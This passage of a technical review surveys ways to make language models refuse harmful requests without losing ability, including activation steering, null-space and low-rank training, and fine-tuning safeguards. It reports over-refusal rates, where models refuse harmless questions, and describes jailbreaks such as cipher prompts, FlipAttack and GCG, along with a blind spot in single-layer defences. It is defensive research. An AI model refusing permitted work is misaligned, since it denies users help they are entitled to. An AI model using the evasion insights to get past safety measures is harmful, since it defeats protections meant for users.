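| 90% | 98% | 63.4 | 88.4% |
| 99% | 99% | 42.1 | 78.0% |

A larger p leaves more directions available for steering, including some that harmless prompts use, so the condition ΔH_b = 0 is only approximately true even for the sampled prompts. The exact choice of p hardly matters between 30% and 60%, but the trade-off between safety and utility returns at high values.

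### Prompts and tokens outside the sample

For new harmless prompts, the outcome depends on how much of each activation lies in the space that the method protects. Sheng and colleagues measured this coverage as a share of the activation's squared length. In the example, the activation (1, 1, 0.4) has a squared length of 2.16, of which 2 lies in the first two dimensions, so its coverage is 93%. In Llama, average coverage of the test prompts was between 96% and 99%, depending on the layer. At 96% coverage, the part outside the protected space is still a fifth as long as the whole activation, since 0.2² = 0.04, but it causes steering only if it points partly along q.

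Coverage can extend to subjects missing from the sample. When the researchers removed all maths prompts from the sample, average coverage of maths problems was still 92%, down from 97%. Accuracy changed by at most two points in Llama and one in Gemma, but Qwen's score on GSM8K fell from 95% to 91%.

The size of the sample mattered more. With 3,000 harmless prompts instead of about 14,000, Llama answered only 58% of XSTest questions, compared with 91%, and its utility score fell from 67 to 53. Results were worse still with 1,000 prompts. A thousand activations span at most 1,000 of Llama's 4,096 dimensions, so at least 3,096 eigenvalues are exactly zero. The usual cut-off selects the smallest 2,458, so steering is exactly zero on every sampled prompt. Over-refusal still rises on new prompts, which the guarantee doesn't cover, because their activations include many directions missing from the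 sample.

*Principled Steering via Null-space Projection for Jailbreak Defense in Vision-Language Models* (2026) applies the approach to models that also take images and reports the same dependence on sample size. Performance on two tests of image understanding improved as the number of harmless activations grew.

The constraint also applies only at the last token of the prompt. Activations at earlier tokens and in the reply can contain other directions, which ΔH_b = 0 does not cover. Good results on long answers, such as worked solutions to maths problems, suggest that the protection often extends to these positions, but the constraint doesn't guarantee it.

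### Harmful prompts that look harmless

AlphaSteer's steering depends only on Ph, so two activations with the same projection receive the same steering. In the three-dimensional example without a penalty, a harmful activation of (6, 3, 0.4) would receive 0.1r, the same as the harmless (1, 1, 0.4). The rest of the harmful activation may contain clear signs of harm, but P removes them if they lie in directions that harmless prompts also use.

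The results for individual jailbreaks suggest that this happens. Llama did worst on cipher prompts, which hide a request in a code. It rejected all of them when the refusal vector was applied to every prompt but only 63% with AlphaSteer, so the vector was effective but AlphaSteer probably applied too little of it. Treating 90% of the eigenvalues as zero, which lets more of each activation through the projection, raised AlphaSteer's rate to 98%.

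Performance can also depend sharply on the steering strength. Against three of four variants of FlipAttack, a family of attacks outside the main test, Llama rejected 84% to 100% of prompts at the default strength but at most 15% at four fifths of that strength. The default seems to be only just strong enough for these prompts.

Mitra (2026) generalises the problem in *Closing the Activation-Cone Blind Spot*. Any defence that decides whether to act by comparing an activation with a harmless reference at a single layer will miss an attack whose activation matches the reference there. Mitra has since reported errors in the evaluation code and no longer stands by the paper's experimental results, but the argument is close to true by definition and doesn't depend on them. It matters in practice only if an attacker can produce such activations and still get a harmful answer, which AlphaSteer makes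 harder by steering at several layers.

Sheng and colleagues tested an attack with full access to the steered model. After 200 steps of optimising GCG prompts, the steered Llama still rejected 95.5% of them, compared with 57.5% for the unaltered model and 79.5% when the refusal vector was applied to every prompt. This is encouraging, but the attack optimised prompts to produce a compliant reply, not specifically to reduce the part of the activation that passes through P. Testing one attack for 200 steps also doesn't show how well a stronger search would do.

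### Independent tests

Canesse and colleagues carried out the most informative check so far, using their benchmark, PatchBench. For each model, the benchmark starts from 50 harmful requests that the model had answered. A language model wrote 19 harmful variants of each request, such as paraphrases and translations, and ten harmless neighbours. Five of the neighbours kept the structure of the request but replaced its content, and five reused its alarming words in a harmless question. A good defence should refuse the original and its variants but answer the neighbours.

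The researchers reimplemented AlphaSteer and three other steering methods and tuned them all with the same validation procedure. The classifier WildGuard identified refusals, and it agreed with the majority of three human annotators on 92.6% of a sample of 202 replies. The table compares each model without steering and with AlphaSteer:

| Model | Harmful prompts refused | Harmless neighbours answered | MMLU accuracy |
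|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 40.1% → 92.5% | 98.6% → 94.2% | 66.5% → 61.6% |
| Mistral 7B | 32.2% → 73.2% | 99.2% → 95.8% | 62.0% → 51.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 31.2% → 87.7% | 97.1% → 73.8% | 68.3% → 65.8% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 18.2% → 65.8% | 98.8% → 94.8% | 58.4% → 48.2% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 18.0% → 79.7% | 98.6% → 74.8% | – |

AlphaSteer's main effect replicates. It made all five models refuse far more harmful prompts, and in three of them it added few needless refusals. Across the first four models, it preserved 90% of answers to harmless neighbours on average, more than the other methods did. CAST preserved 80%, and steering every prompt preserved 52%. The closest competitor was AdaSteer, which varies the strength of two directions, one for refusal and one for harmfulness. It refused more harmful prompts than AlphaSteer (85% against 80%) but answered fewer harmless neighbours (83% against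 90%).

The claim that utility is unaffected does not replicate. Llama 3.1 8B, which lost only 1.2 points on XSTest in the original study, refused about a quarter of the harmless neighbours. Most of the refused prompts shared the structure of a harmful request rather than its vocabulary. XSTest would detect little of this because it mainly tests whether alarming words cause refusals. The model probably refused these prompts because few of the harmless prompts sampled from Alpaca and CoCoNot had the elaborate structure of a jailbreak, so the projection did not protect that structure.

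MMLU accuracy fell by about ten points in Mistral and Gemma, far more than any loss Sheng and colleagues saw on maths. The MMLU prompts included five solved examples before each question, a format that the harmless sample may not have covered. The implementation also used different harmful prompts from the original and chose layers differently, and it was tuned only for refusals and acceptances. The drop may therefore be partly due to this version of AlphaSteer, but the method's guarantee is less useful if protecting utility still requires careful tuning.

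Llama 4 Scout, with 109 billion weights in total, is the only large model in these tests. Of the four methods, AlphaSteer produced the most refusals of harmful prompts on Scout, and also the most needless refusals. With every prompt steered, Scout answered 94.5% of the harmless neighbours but refused only 62.5% of harmful prompts. The ranking of methods in small models is therefore a poor guide to their ranking in larger ones.

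Two papers on rival methods also compare them with AlphaSteer. *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* (2025) reran AlphaSteer to reduce toxic text and found a worse trade-off than with its own method, especially in Qwen 2.5 7B. But the rerun averaged activations over tokens instead of using the last one, so it isn't a direct replication. *TERM* (2026) reports over-refusal on XSTest of 1.2% in Llama, 1.2% in Qwen and 5.2% in Gemma, against 8.8%, 4.4% and 20.8% for AlphaSteer. The AlphaSteer figures match those Sheng and colleagues published. They measured 7.6% over-refusal in Llama before any steering, so either the newer method also corrects needless refusals that the model already made, or the two teams counted refusals differently.

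Sheng and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test reasoning models, and Canesse and colleagues did not include any either. These models write long reasoning before they answer, so their answers begin far from the one token position where the null-space constraint applies.

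## Can safety be trained in without loss of other abilities?

Steering has to run alongside the model whenever somebody uses it. Developers more often train refusals into the weights, and this training can weaken other abilities. Researchers call the loss a safety tax. *SAVeR²* (2026) defines it for reasoning models:

safety tax = (reasoning score before safety training) − (reasoning score after it)

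If the difference is zero or negative, there is no safety tax. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) extends the term to general abilities such as conversation and coding, but its definition assumes that the loss is inevitable, which is the point in dispute. An older name for the safety tax is "alignment tax", which *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) traces to work by Askell and others in 2021.

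### How large is the tax?

Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) introduced the newer name in *Safety Tax*. They fine-tuned all the weights of s1.1-32B, a reasoning model built on Qwen 2.5 32B, on 1,000 harmful questions with safe replies. One dataset, DirectRefusal, gave every question the same short thought followed by a refusal. The other, SafeChain, contained long chains of reasoning. Accuracy in the table is averaged over competition maths (AIME 2024 and MATH500) and graduate-level science (GPQA). A classifier judged the replies to 1,000 harmful test questions.

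| Model | Reasoning accuracy | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 32B, before reasoning training | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| s1.1-32B | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| s1.1-32B after SafeChain | 56.3% | 30.8% |
| s1.1-32B after DirectRefusal | 32.5% | 0.8% |

Training with SafeChain lowered reasoning accuracy by 7.1 points. DirectRefusal lowered it by 30.9 points, more than the 22.6 points that reasoning training had added. In two other 32B reasoning models, DirectRefusal lowered GPQA accuracy by about 15 points. SafeChain lowered accuracy by only 1.0 point in one of them, but it reduced harmful answers only from 50.7% to 42.1%. It lowered the other model's accuracy by 8.1 points without making it safer.

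Some of this drop in performance may be needless refusal rather than lost ability. DirectRefusal contains no harmless questions, so a model can lower its training loss by cutting its reasoning short and refusing every question. *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs* (Xue and Mirzasoleiman, 2025) reports that fully fine-tuned models often refused coding problems. The usual evaluation software hid these refusals by writing the start of the reply for the model, which pushed it into producing code. Xue and Mirzasoleiman suspect that this is why the SafeChain paper reported little damage to coding. Needless refusal still leaves the user without a program, but it should be easier to fix than lost ability because the model can still write one.

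### Keeping the update in a null space

In *Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization*, Niu, Xiao and colleagues (2025) tried to prevent the loss by restricting the directions in which training can change the weights. Their method, NSPO, runs a sample of ordinary text through the original model and records the vector that enters a weight matrix W at each token. These vectors form the columns of a matrix K. If safety training adds a change Δ to W such that ΔK = 0, then (W + Δ)K = WK, so the altered matrix gives the same outputs on the sampled text as before. If every altered matrix meets this condition exactly, each layer passes unchanged vectors to the next, and the model's final output on that text stays the same.

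The safety training itself uses reinforcement learning. For each prompt, the model writes a group of replies, and a safety classifier gives each one a reward. Each reply then receives a score relative to its group:

advantage = (reward − group's average reward) ÷ (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Training raises the probability of replies with a positive advantage and lowers that of the others. The gradient G specifies how to change each entry of W to do this. NSPO replaces G with GP at every step, where P is the null-space projection that AlphaSteer also uses. Because PK = 0, GPK = 0 at every step, so the total change to W multiplied by K is also zero.

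Suppose ordinary text uses only the first two entries of a three-entry input, and one row of G is (3, 0, 4). The projection reduces it to (0, 0, 4). Its dot product with the original row is positive (16), so a small enough step still improves safety. A row of (3, 0, 0) would become zero, and the model could learn nothing from it. The projection can therefore slow or stop safety training, but it cannot make a small enough step reduce safety.

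As with AlphaSteer, the protection is only approximate, because Niu and colleagues treat eigenvalues up to 0.0005 as zero. The argument also assumes plain gradient descent. Adam, a common optimiser for language models, rescales each entry of the gradient separately, which can break the constraint. If K contains only the input (1, −2), a gradient row of (2, 1) satisfies the constraint because 2 − 2 = 0. Rescaled to (1, 1), the row gives 1 − 2 = −1 and changes the output. To keep the protection, the projection would have to come after the rescaling.

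### What NSPO preserved

Niu and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B on 11,000 examples from PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset with human safety labels, and used Llama Guard 4 to assign rewards. They built K from 1,000 examples of common-sense instructions, maths and code. The first three rows of the table show attack success rates, and the rest show performance on ordinary tasks.

| Test | Llama 3 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
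|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 7.5% → 0.2% | 13.8% → 0.5% |
| SORRY-Bench | 34.2% → 16.8% | 41.9% → 19.5% |
| ALERT | 3.8% → 1.0% | 8.6% → 0.8% |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 63.8% → 63.6% | 71.7% → 71.7% |
| GSM8K (arithmetic) | 75.4% → 76.4% | 81.7% → 82.0% |
| MATH (competition problems) | 27.6% → 27.1% | 74.8% → 75.1% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 13.4% → 13.4% | 24.1% → 24.1% |
| AlpacaEval (instructions) | 96.2% → 93.2% | 94.4% → 94.3% |

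Other methods caused larger losses of ability. Preference optimisation on the safety labels alone reduced Llama's GSM8K score to 62.6%. W-DOOR, which combines refusal training with unlearning of harmful replies, left Qwen slightly safer than NSPO did on SORRY-Bench (15.0%), but halved its MATH score to 37.2%.

A comparison with ordinary reinforcement learning better isolates the effect of the projection. The standard algorithm, GRPO, adds a penalty when the model's output probabilities move away from those of the original model. Models trained without this penalty became safe but lost general ability, while those trained with it kept their abilities but gained much less safety. NSPO, which replaces the penalty with the projection, did well on both safety and general ability.

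The choice of protected directions seems to have mattered surprisingly little, though. In Qwen, GSM8K accuracy was about the same whether K was built only from code (83.2%) or only from maths (82.9%). Changing the eigenvalue threshold by a factor of 100 changed the score by about one point. Code and maths may share most of their input directions, or this training might have done little harm to arithmetic even without the protection.

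A comparison by another group adds to that doubt. In *PolicyAlign*, Wu, Fang and colleagues (2026) ran NSPO on three models as a baseline for their own method. They also ran GRPO with a reward model that had access to a written safety policy. The table gives the average score on three tests of knowledge, science and maths.

| Model | Original | NSPO | GRPO with policy | Supervised fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
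| Llama 3.2 3B | 24.7 | 24.3 | 24.8 | 21.3 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 43.8 | 43.6 | 43.6 | 38.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 51.8 | 51.0 | 51.0 | 46.7 |

The finding that NSPO causes little loss of other abilities has been replicated, but reinforcement learning without the null-space constraint did at least as well and reached slightly better average safety. Much of the benefit may therefore come from replacing supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning. These results are from ordinary chat models, and NSPO has not been tested on the hardest case, a reasoning model like the one that showed the 31-point loss.

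### Low-rank training of reasoning models

Xue and Mirzasoleiman fine-tuned a reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, on DirectRefusal and found that the weight change in most layers had a stable rank of about 40 to 100. Since earlier work had linked refusal to one or a few directions, they suspected that many of these changes were unnecessary for safety and interfered with reasoning. LoRA would prevent most of them by restricting updates to a low rank.

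They compared full fine-tuning with rank-1 LoRA in the MLP layers, using the same refusal data. Besides the 14B model, they tested a 7B Qwen model and an 8B Llama model, both also trained on outputs of DeepSeek-R1. They measured reasoning on AIME 2024, GPQA and two sets of programming problems, HumanEval and MBPP, and safety on harmful requests from StrongREJECT and BeaverTails.

In all three models, LoRA made refusals about as reliable as full fine-tuning did, while reasoning stayed close to its original level. The 14B model lost a little on programming and the 8B model a little on AIME. The 7B model improved slightly. The researchers then varied the setup in the 14B model to find the smallest update that worked:

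- **Rank:** rank 1 gave the best trade-off of the ranks tried on AIME and close to the best on GPQA.
- **Part of the MLP:** changing only the up-projection, the matrix that expands the vector inside the MLP, worked about as well as changing the whole MLP. On programming it worked better. The other two matrices gave worse results.
- **Layers:** of three blocks of 16 layers, the middle one (17 to 32 of 48) was clearly the best. It matched an update to every layer on AIME and GPQA and came close on programming.

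This is good evidence that a model can learn to refuse plain harmful requests without a high-rank change. It is weaker evidence that high rank caused the loss of reasoning ability, because LoRA also affects how far the weights move, and a smaller change could preserve reasoning ability whatever its rank. Comparing full and low-rank updates of equal size would separate the two explanations.

A simplified model shows how rank alone could matter. Xue and Mirzasoleiman treat reasoning and safety as two linear maps whose inputs lie in perpendicular subspaces, apart from some noise. In the safety data, the directions that reasoning uses contain only noise, so full training eventually learns to ignore them and erases the old ability. LoRA has too few ranks to erase everything. Once it has enough to learn the safety task, only the spare ones can do damage:

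error on the old task ≤ C × (spare ranks) ÷ (stable rank of the old task's weights)

C is the error of a model that always outputs zero, and the formula omits a term that vanishes as the noise shrinks. With two spare ranks, the error is at most 2% of C if the old task has a stable rank of 100, and at most 50% if the stable rank is 4. So a complex ability, spread over many directions, should survive better than a simple one.

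The researchers argue that reasoning is complex in this sense and that following instructions is less so. This fits their finding that LoRA gave no useful trade-off when they trained Qwen2 1.5B, a small chat model, and tested it on instruction-following tasks. But that model also differs from the others in size and training, and they did not measure the stable rank of reasoning or instruction following.

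### Which directions and how many

A null-space constraint restricts which input directions an update can respond to, but doesn't limit their number within the null space. LoRA limits the number, but training determines which directions the update responds to. In the simplified model, the safety update doesn't affect reasoning because safety and reasoning are assumed to use perpendicular inputs, but real updates may respond to inputs that reasoning also uses.

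Suppose a layer passes on a vector of four entries unchanged. A maths problem produces (3, 1, 0, 0), and the model needs both non-zero entries to solve it. A harmful request produces (1, 0, 2, 2). The model refuses if the third and fourth entries together exceed the first by more than 3.5. Here the difference is only 3, so it answers. Two updates would fix this:

| Update | Rank | Harmful request | Difference | Maths problem |
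|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set the first entry to zero | 1 | (0, 0, 2, 2) | 4, refuses | (0, 1, 0, 0) |
| Double the third and fourth entries | 2 | (1, 0, 4, 4) | 7, refuses | (3, 1, 0, 0) |

The rank-1 update destroys information that the maths problem needs. The rank-2 update satisfies ΔK = 0 for maths, so it does not harm maths ability. But if harmful requests differed from maths problems only in the first two entries, the null-space constraint would block every update that could affect the two differently.

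In real models, low rank alone isn't enough to preserve other abilities. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, compared LoRA with a different kind of projection, which removes from each safety gradient g its components along the loss gradients of a few individual samples of ordinary data. If g₁ is the gradient for one sample, a small weight change δ changes the loss on that sample by about g₁ᵀδ, so making δ perpendicular to g₁ keeps the loss nearly constant. This guarantees less than ΔK = 0, because individual outputs can still change as long as the average loss does not.

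Two chat models were trained on 10,000 safety examples, first with supervised fine-tuning and then with preference optimisation. The table shows their scores on IFEval, which tests how well a model follows precise instructions.

| Training | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Before safety training | 67.3% | 64.3% |
| Full fine-tuning | 43.3% | 51.9% |
| LoRA | 16.8% | 29.4% |
| Gradient projection | 57.7% | 64.0% |

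LoRA did more damage here than full fine-tuning. Llama's GPQA score also fell from 22.9% to 10.3%, well below the 25% expected from guessing among four options. Losing knowledge alone would leave the score near 25%, so the model was probably refusing or failing to answer in the required form. With preference optimisation alone, though, LoRA did less damage than full fine-tuning, and Llama scored 59.0% on IFEval compared with 41.2%.

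Xue and Mirzasoleiman combined the two restrictions by projecting rank-4 LoRA updates away from the 64 leading singular directions of the original weights, on both the input and output sides. The projection reduced safety, so they had to enlarge the remaining update to recover it. The trade-off between safety and ability improved on AIME, GPQA and MBPP but became slightly worse on HumanEval. The weights amplify those singular directions most, but reasoning may use different ones. Projecting a LoRA update with a K recorded from reasoning text would combine the two ideas more closely.

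### Abilities, requests and attacks left out of the tests

Protecting a model's abilities using a sample of data may not preserve abilities the sample doesn't represent. When Sun and colleagues protected only a sample of helpful answers, Qwen's score on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, fell from 3.3% to 1.9%. With a sample about truthfulness, the score was 3.2%. These scores fit the expected pattern, though they are close to the bottom of the scale. The protected directions can also go out of date. When Sun and colleagues computed them only once, the score fell to 1.5%, about the same as with no protection.

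Niu and colleagues mostly tested the kinds of ability they had sampled. They took their maths examples from GSM8K, which was also one of the tests, and their common-sense examples from the source that supplied AlpacaEval's questions. Their tests of general knowledge and harder maths went beyond these samples, but no test covered, for example, translation or long conversations. LoRA doesn't use such a sample, so developers can discover a loss of ability only by testing for it.

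Neither of the two main studies reports over-refusal on harmless requests that sound dangerous. Maths problems and programming exercises reveal little about it. Wu and colleagues did test this for NSPO, along with two collections of adversarial prompts, WildJailbreak and Fortress:

| Model | Harmless XSTest questions answered | WildJailbreak attack success | Fortress attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
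| Llama 3.2 3B | 92.0% → 83.6% | 38.6% → 11.9% | 32.4% → 10.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 94.4% → 84.8% | 62.3% → 13.7% | 61.0% → 18.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 96.4% → 87.6% | 47.8% → 4.9% | 46.4% → 9.8% |

All three models refused 8 to 10 more of every 100 harmless questions, while their average scores on ordinary tests fell by less than one point. The null space of maths, code and common-sense text doesn't protect the model's behaviour on questions such as how to kill a computer process, which may share more directions with harmful requests than with arithmetic. Adding such questions to K should help, but would also leave fewer directions for learning to refuse.

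The gains against adversarial prompts are substantial, but they were measured on fixed collections of prompts, and a real attacker can adapt to the trained model. Xue and Mirzasoleiman excluded jailbreaks from their study, arguing that they require other defences, so the evidence for rank-1 safety training covers only plain requests. Sun and colleagues tested Qwen 2.5 7B with an adaptive attack, which optimises a prompt against the model itself. The attack succeeded 82% of the time against the original model and 54% after ordinary preference optimisation. Gradient projection lowered this to 24%. The model was still vulnerable, but protecting its general ability did not make it easier to attack.

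## Can later fine-tuning be kept from damaging safety?

Companies often fine-tune safety-trained models on their own data, and this can weaken refusal even when the data contain nothing harmful. To measure the effect, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B separately on random examples from the harmless Alpaca instructions. They then tested each model on HEx-PHI, a benchmark of harmful requests. The figures are averages over two training runs.

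| Fine-tuning | Llama: harmful requests answered | Llama: MMLU | Qwen: harmful requests answered | Qwen: MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.2% | 68.6% | 7.3% | 74.3% |
| 100 examples, all weights | 75.4% | 55.0% | 63.6% | 69.7% |
| 5,000 examples, all weights | 71.2% | 28.0% | 57.9% | 50.6% |
| 100 examples, LoRA | 2.4% | 68.2% | 4.5% | 74.2% |
| 5,000 examples, LoRA | 44.8% | 65.3% | 9.1% | 71.7% |

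Training made five passes over the 100 examples in batches of 20, so 25 updates were enough to undo most of the model's refusals. Extra safety training beforehand did not prevent this. Guo and colleagues made two more versions of each model that initially answered none of the harmful requests, but after training on the same 100 examples, these versions answered 60% to 86% of the requests.

The researchers say safety is far more fragile than other abilities. The Llama results only partly support this, because the model also lost about a third of its MMLU accuracy above the 25% expected from guessing. The Qwen results are better evidence, because that model lost less than a tenth of its accuracy above guessing and still answered most harmful requests. LoRA prevented the early damage in both models, but with 5,000 examples Llama again answered nearly half of the harmful requests, so low rank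 alone is not enough to protect safety in longer training.

### Protecting a layer's output directions

Li, Si and colleagues (2025), in *SaLoRA*, changed LoRA so that it cannot alter the main directions of a layer's output on harmful prompts. They run about 300 harmful prompts with safe replies through the original model and record the vectors that enter each layer as the columns of X. SVD of the outputs WX gives the leading output directions, which form the columns of U. This is the calculation that Wei and colleagues used to find safety ranks. The method then adds a fixed matrix to the update:

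C = I − UUᵀ

new output = Wx + C(BA − B₀A₀)x

B and A are the trainable matrices, and B₀ and A₀ are their starting values, so the model is unchanged when training begins. Because UᵀC = 0, the output's component along U stays the same for every input.

The researchers wanted the update's output on harmful prompts to overlap as little as possible with the original output. They could not minimise this overlap directly because B and A are unknown before training. Instead, they minimised the size of CᵀWX, which limits the overlap. Setting C to zero would eliminate the overlap but prevent learning, so they let C remove only a chosen number of directions.

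Suppose U contains the single direction (1, 0), a harmful prompt produces the output (5, 1), and training would add (−3, 4). C reduces the addition to (0, 4), so the new output is (5, 5), with the first entry unchanged and the second up from 1. If a larger second entry makes a later layer favour compliance, the model may stop refusing. Ponkshe and colleagues found that harmful updates don't have to pass through the leading output directions of the alignment update, although they took those directions from weight differences, not activations.

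Li and colleagues designed the method after examining Llama 2 7B. They trained linear classifiers on the original model's activations to distinguish harmful prompts paired with safe replies from harmless material. After LoRA fine-tuning, the same classifiers' accuracy fell by more than 10% at every layer. They concluded that LoRA changes the features that normally trigger refusal.

They also argued that ordinary gradients disturb the safety part of the weights whenever harmless prompts activate it. Their lower bound on the disturbance is proportional to the smallest singular value of a gradient matrix, so it guarantees little when that value is close to zero.

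In the paper's experiments, SaLoRA preserved safety better than other adapter methods, including adapters combined with separate safety techniques, and performed as well or better on the new tasks. It requires three extra SVDs for each layer before training. The SVD of the layer's outputs on harmful prompts gives C. The other two, of its outputs on the new task's data and of W, give the starting values B₀ and A₀. SaLoRA chooses the starting values this way because C makes the adapter matrices harder to train. As with ordinary LoRA, developers can add the finished update to W. SaLoRA does not need the base version of the model, unlike Safe LoRA, which corrects an adapter after training.

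### Protecting the response to harmful prompts

GuardSpace, the method in *A Guardrail for Safety Preservation*, restricts the inputs that an update can respond to. The columns of X are again the vectors that enter a layer on harmful prompts. The method computes a projection P with PX = 0, using the same construction as AlphaSteer, and multiplies the update by it:

W_new = W + (BA − B₀A₀)P

It follows that W_new X = WX. NSPO keeps a model's outputs on ordinary text fixed while the model learns to refuse, whereas GuardSpace keeps the outputs on harmful prompts fixed while the model learns an ordinary task. Unlike SaLoRA, GuardSpace protects every output direction, but only for inputs that resemble the sampled prompts.

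GuardSpace also chooses which part of the weights to train. It multiplies W by S = XXᵀ, which emphasises the input directions that harmful prompts activate, and applies SVD to the product. Multiplying each term of the SVD by S⁻¹ gives terms that sum to W. Those with large singular values contribute most to the layer's output on harmful prompts, so GuardSpace freezes them and uses the 128 terms with the smallest singular values as the starting values B₀A₀.

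Its developers fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on GSM8K arithmetic problems, with harmful examples mixed into some versions of the data. They then used a moderation classifier to assess the model's replies to new harmful prompts. The best competing method in this test was AsFT, which penalises updates along harmful directions.

| Method | Harmful replies, clean data | Harmful replies, 10% harmful data | Harmful replies, 20% harmful data | Average GSM8K accuracy |
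|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA | 8.8% | 56.0% | 60.0% | 24.5% |
| AsFT | 2.4% | 14.4% | 20.8% | 24.3% |
| GuardSpace | 2.8% | 3.6% | 2.4% | 25.9% |

The accuracy figures are averages over five mixtures. Before fine-tuning, the model gave harmful replies to 2.4% of prompts and solved 13.8% of the problems. GuardSpace therefore kept safety close to its original level while preserving the model's gains in arithmetic. Its advantage comes almost entirely from contaminated data, since AsFT did slightly better on clean data.

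Results on newer models were mixed. In Qwen 2 7B, GuardSpace reduced harmful replies from 30.0% with LoRA to 3.2%, and accuracy was one point lower. In Gemma 2 9B, it reduced them from 50.0% to 2.8%, but accuracy fell from 77.2% before fine-tuning to 70.2%. The simpler method of mixing safety examples into the training data also reduced harmful replies to 2.8%, with an accuracy of 76.2%.

Nearly all of the protection comes from the projection. Without it, Llama 2's rate of harmful replies rose from 3.6% to 52.0%. With the projection but ordinary LoRA starting values, the rate was only 5.2%. Freezing the weights that contribute most on harmful prompts therefore did little by itself, which agrees with experiments by Wei and colleagues in which freezing individual weights had a weak effect.

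The projection needs a few hundred harmful prompts. With 120, 24.8% of replies were harmful, but with more than about 220, the rate stayed between 4% and 6%. The main experiments used 520. If each prompt contributes ten tokens, X has 5,200 columns, more than the 4,096 dimensions of Llama 2's activations. As with AlphaSteer, the exact null space would then probably be empty, and W_new X = WX would be only approximately true. The equation also covers only the prompt, so it can preserve the start of a refusal but not necessarily the text that follows.

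### Removing the conflicting part of a gradient

Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Preserving Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs*, proposed safety-preserving fine-tuning (SPF), which computes two gradients at every step instead of protecting a fixed set of directions. The utility gradient g_u comes from a batch of the customer's examples, and the safety gradient g_s comes from a single refusal example. Each gradient points in the direction that increases its own loss, so training moves the weights the opposite way.

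The two goals conflict when the inner product g_sᵀg_u is negative. A small utility step would then make the refusal less likely, so SPF removes the part of the step responsible. When the inner product is zero or positive, a small utility step does not increase the safety loss, and SPF applies it unchanged.

Take a model with only two weights, and suppose that

g_u = (3, −4) and g_s = (1, 2)

The inner product is 3 − 8 = −5, so there is a conflict. The squared length of g_s is 5, and the projection gives

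g_u − (−5 ÷ 5) g_s = (3, −4) + (1, 2) = (4, −2)

The new gradient is perpendicular to g_s, because 4 − 4 = 0. With a learning rate of 0.1, the original step would have been (−0.3, 0.4), which to first order would have lowered the utility loss by 2.5 and raised the safety loss by 0.5. To the same order, the projected step of (−0.4, 0.2) lowers the utility loss by 2.0 and leaves the safety loss unchanged, so 80% of the improvement on the new task remains. If g_u had been (3, 4), its inner product with g_s would have been 11, and SPF would have kept the whole step.

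In a language model, the gradient for each weight matrix is itself a matrix. SPF applies SVD to the safety gradient G_s, keeps its k leading output directions as the columns of U, and computes

G = G_u − UUᵀG_u

This removes more than the projection in the example did, since it blocks the k output directions for every input. Zhang and colleagues found that k between 10 and 20 worked best. With k at 100 or more, Llama's maths accuracy dropped noticeably.

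A small k is enough because safety gradients have low effective rank. In the three models tested, ten singular directions contained 85% to 90% of the safety gradient's squared norm, compared with 32% to 48% for gradients from maths or code. The directions from one refusal also overlapped by more than 0.8 with those from a full batch. The length and variety of the texts may explain part of the gap between safety gradients and those from maths or code. A weight matrix's gradient is a sum of one rank-1 matrix per token, so a refusal of 12 tokens produces a gradient of rank 12 at most.

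The researchers fine-tuned each model for five epochs (passes through the data) on 100 harmful examples or on about 7,500 maths problems, and tested safety on HEx-PHI.

| Model and data | Attack success before | After ordinary fine-tuning | After SPF | Maths accuracy, ordinary → SPF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, harmful | 1.5% | 95.5% | 1.9% | – |
| Mistral 7B, harmful | 23.6% | 98.5% | 24.0% | – |
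| Qwen 2.5 7B, harmful | 12.1% | 98.8% | 12.4% | – |
| Llama 3.1 8B, maths | 1.5% | 7.6% | 0.0% | 84.9% → 84.7% |
| Mistral 7B, maths | 23.6% | 29.4% | 1.8% | 51.5% → 51.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, maths | 12.1% | 14.5% | 0.3% | 80.9% → 80.9% |

SPF kept the models about as safe as before when the fine-tuning data were harmful, and made them much safer when the data were maths problems. A method that only preserved safety would have left Mistral near 23.6% in both cases. SPF's rule for conflicts can explain the difference, because it keeps any step that helps safety and removes the harmful part of the others. Safety can therefore improve over many steps, but harmful examples probably produce very few steps that help it. Another possible reason is that the models became more inclined to refuse in general, which a maths test would barely detect.

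SPF also protected against jailbreaks. Optimised GCG prompts succeeded against Llama 21.6% of the time before fine-tuning, 58.8% after ordinary fine-tuning on code, and 5.2% after SPF. The strongest attack still succeeded against Mistral in 33.6% of attempts.

SPF increased Llama's training time on a mixture of maths and harmful data by 28%, from 1.26 to 1.61 GPU hours. The next-best defence, DeepAlign, took 1.98 hours and used 256 safety examples. The choice of SPF's single safety example matters somewhat, because a refusal about one specific kind of harm did not always protect against others, while a general refusal did.

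Zhang and colleagues also prove that SPF barely slows learning. The proof assumes that the directions SPF removes are random with respect to the utility gradient. This assumption contradicts their finding that safety and utility gradients are often in conflict, so the measured maths scores are better evidence than the proof.

### The objection from curvature

In *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026) argue that keeping an update perpendicular to safety-critical directions gives false reassurance. Even if the first step avoids those directions, later steps may turn towards them because the gradient changes as the weights change.

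They analyse gradient flow, an idealised form of training with infinitely small steps. Let g be the gradient of the fine-tuning loss at the start, and H the matrix of rates at which each entry of g changes with each weight. After a short time t, the weights have moved by approximately

−t g + (t²/2) H g

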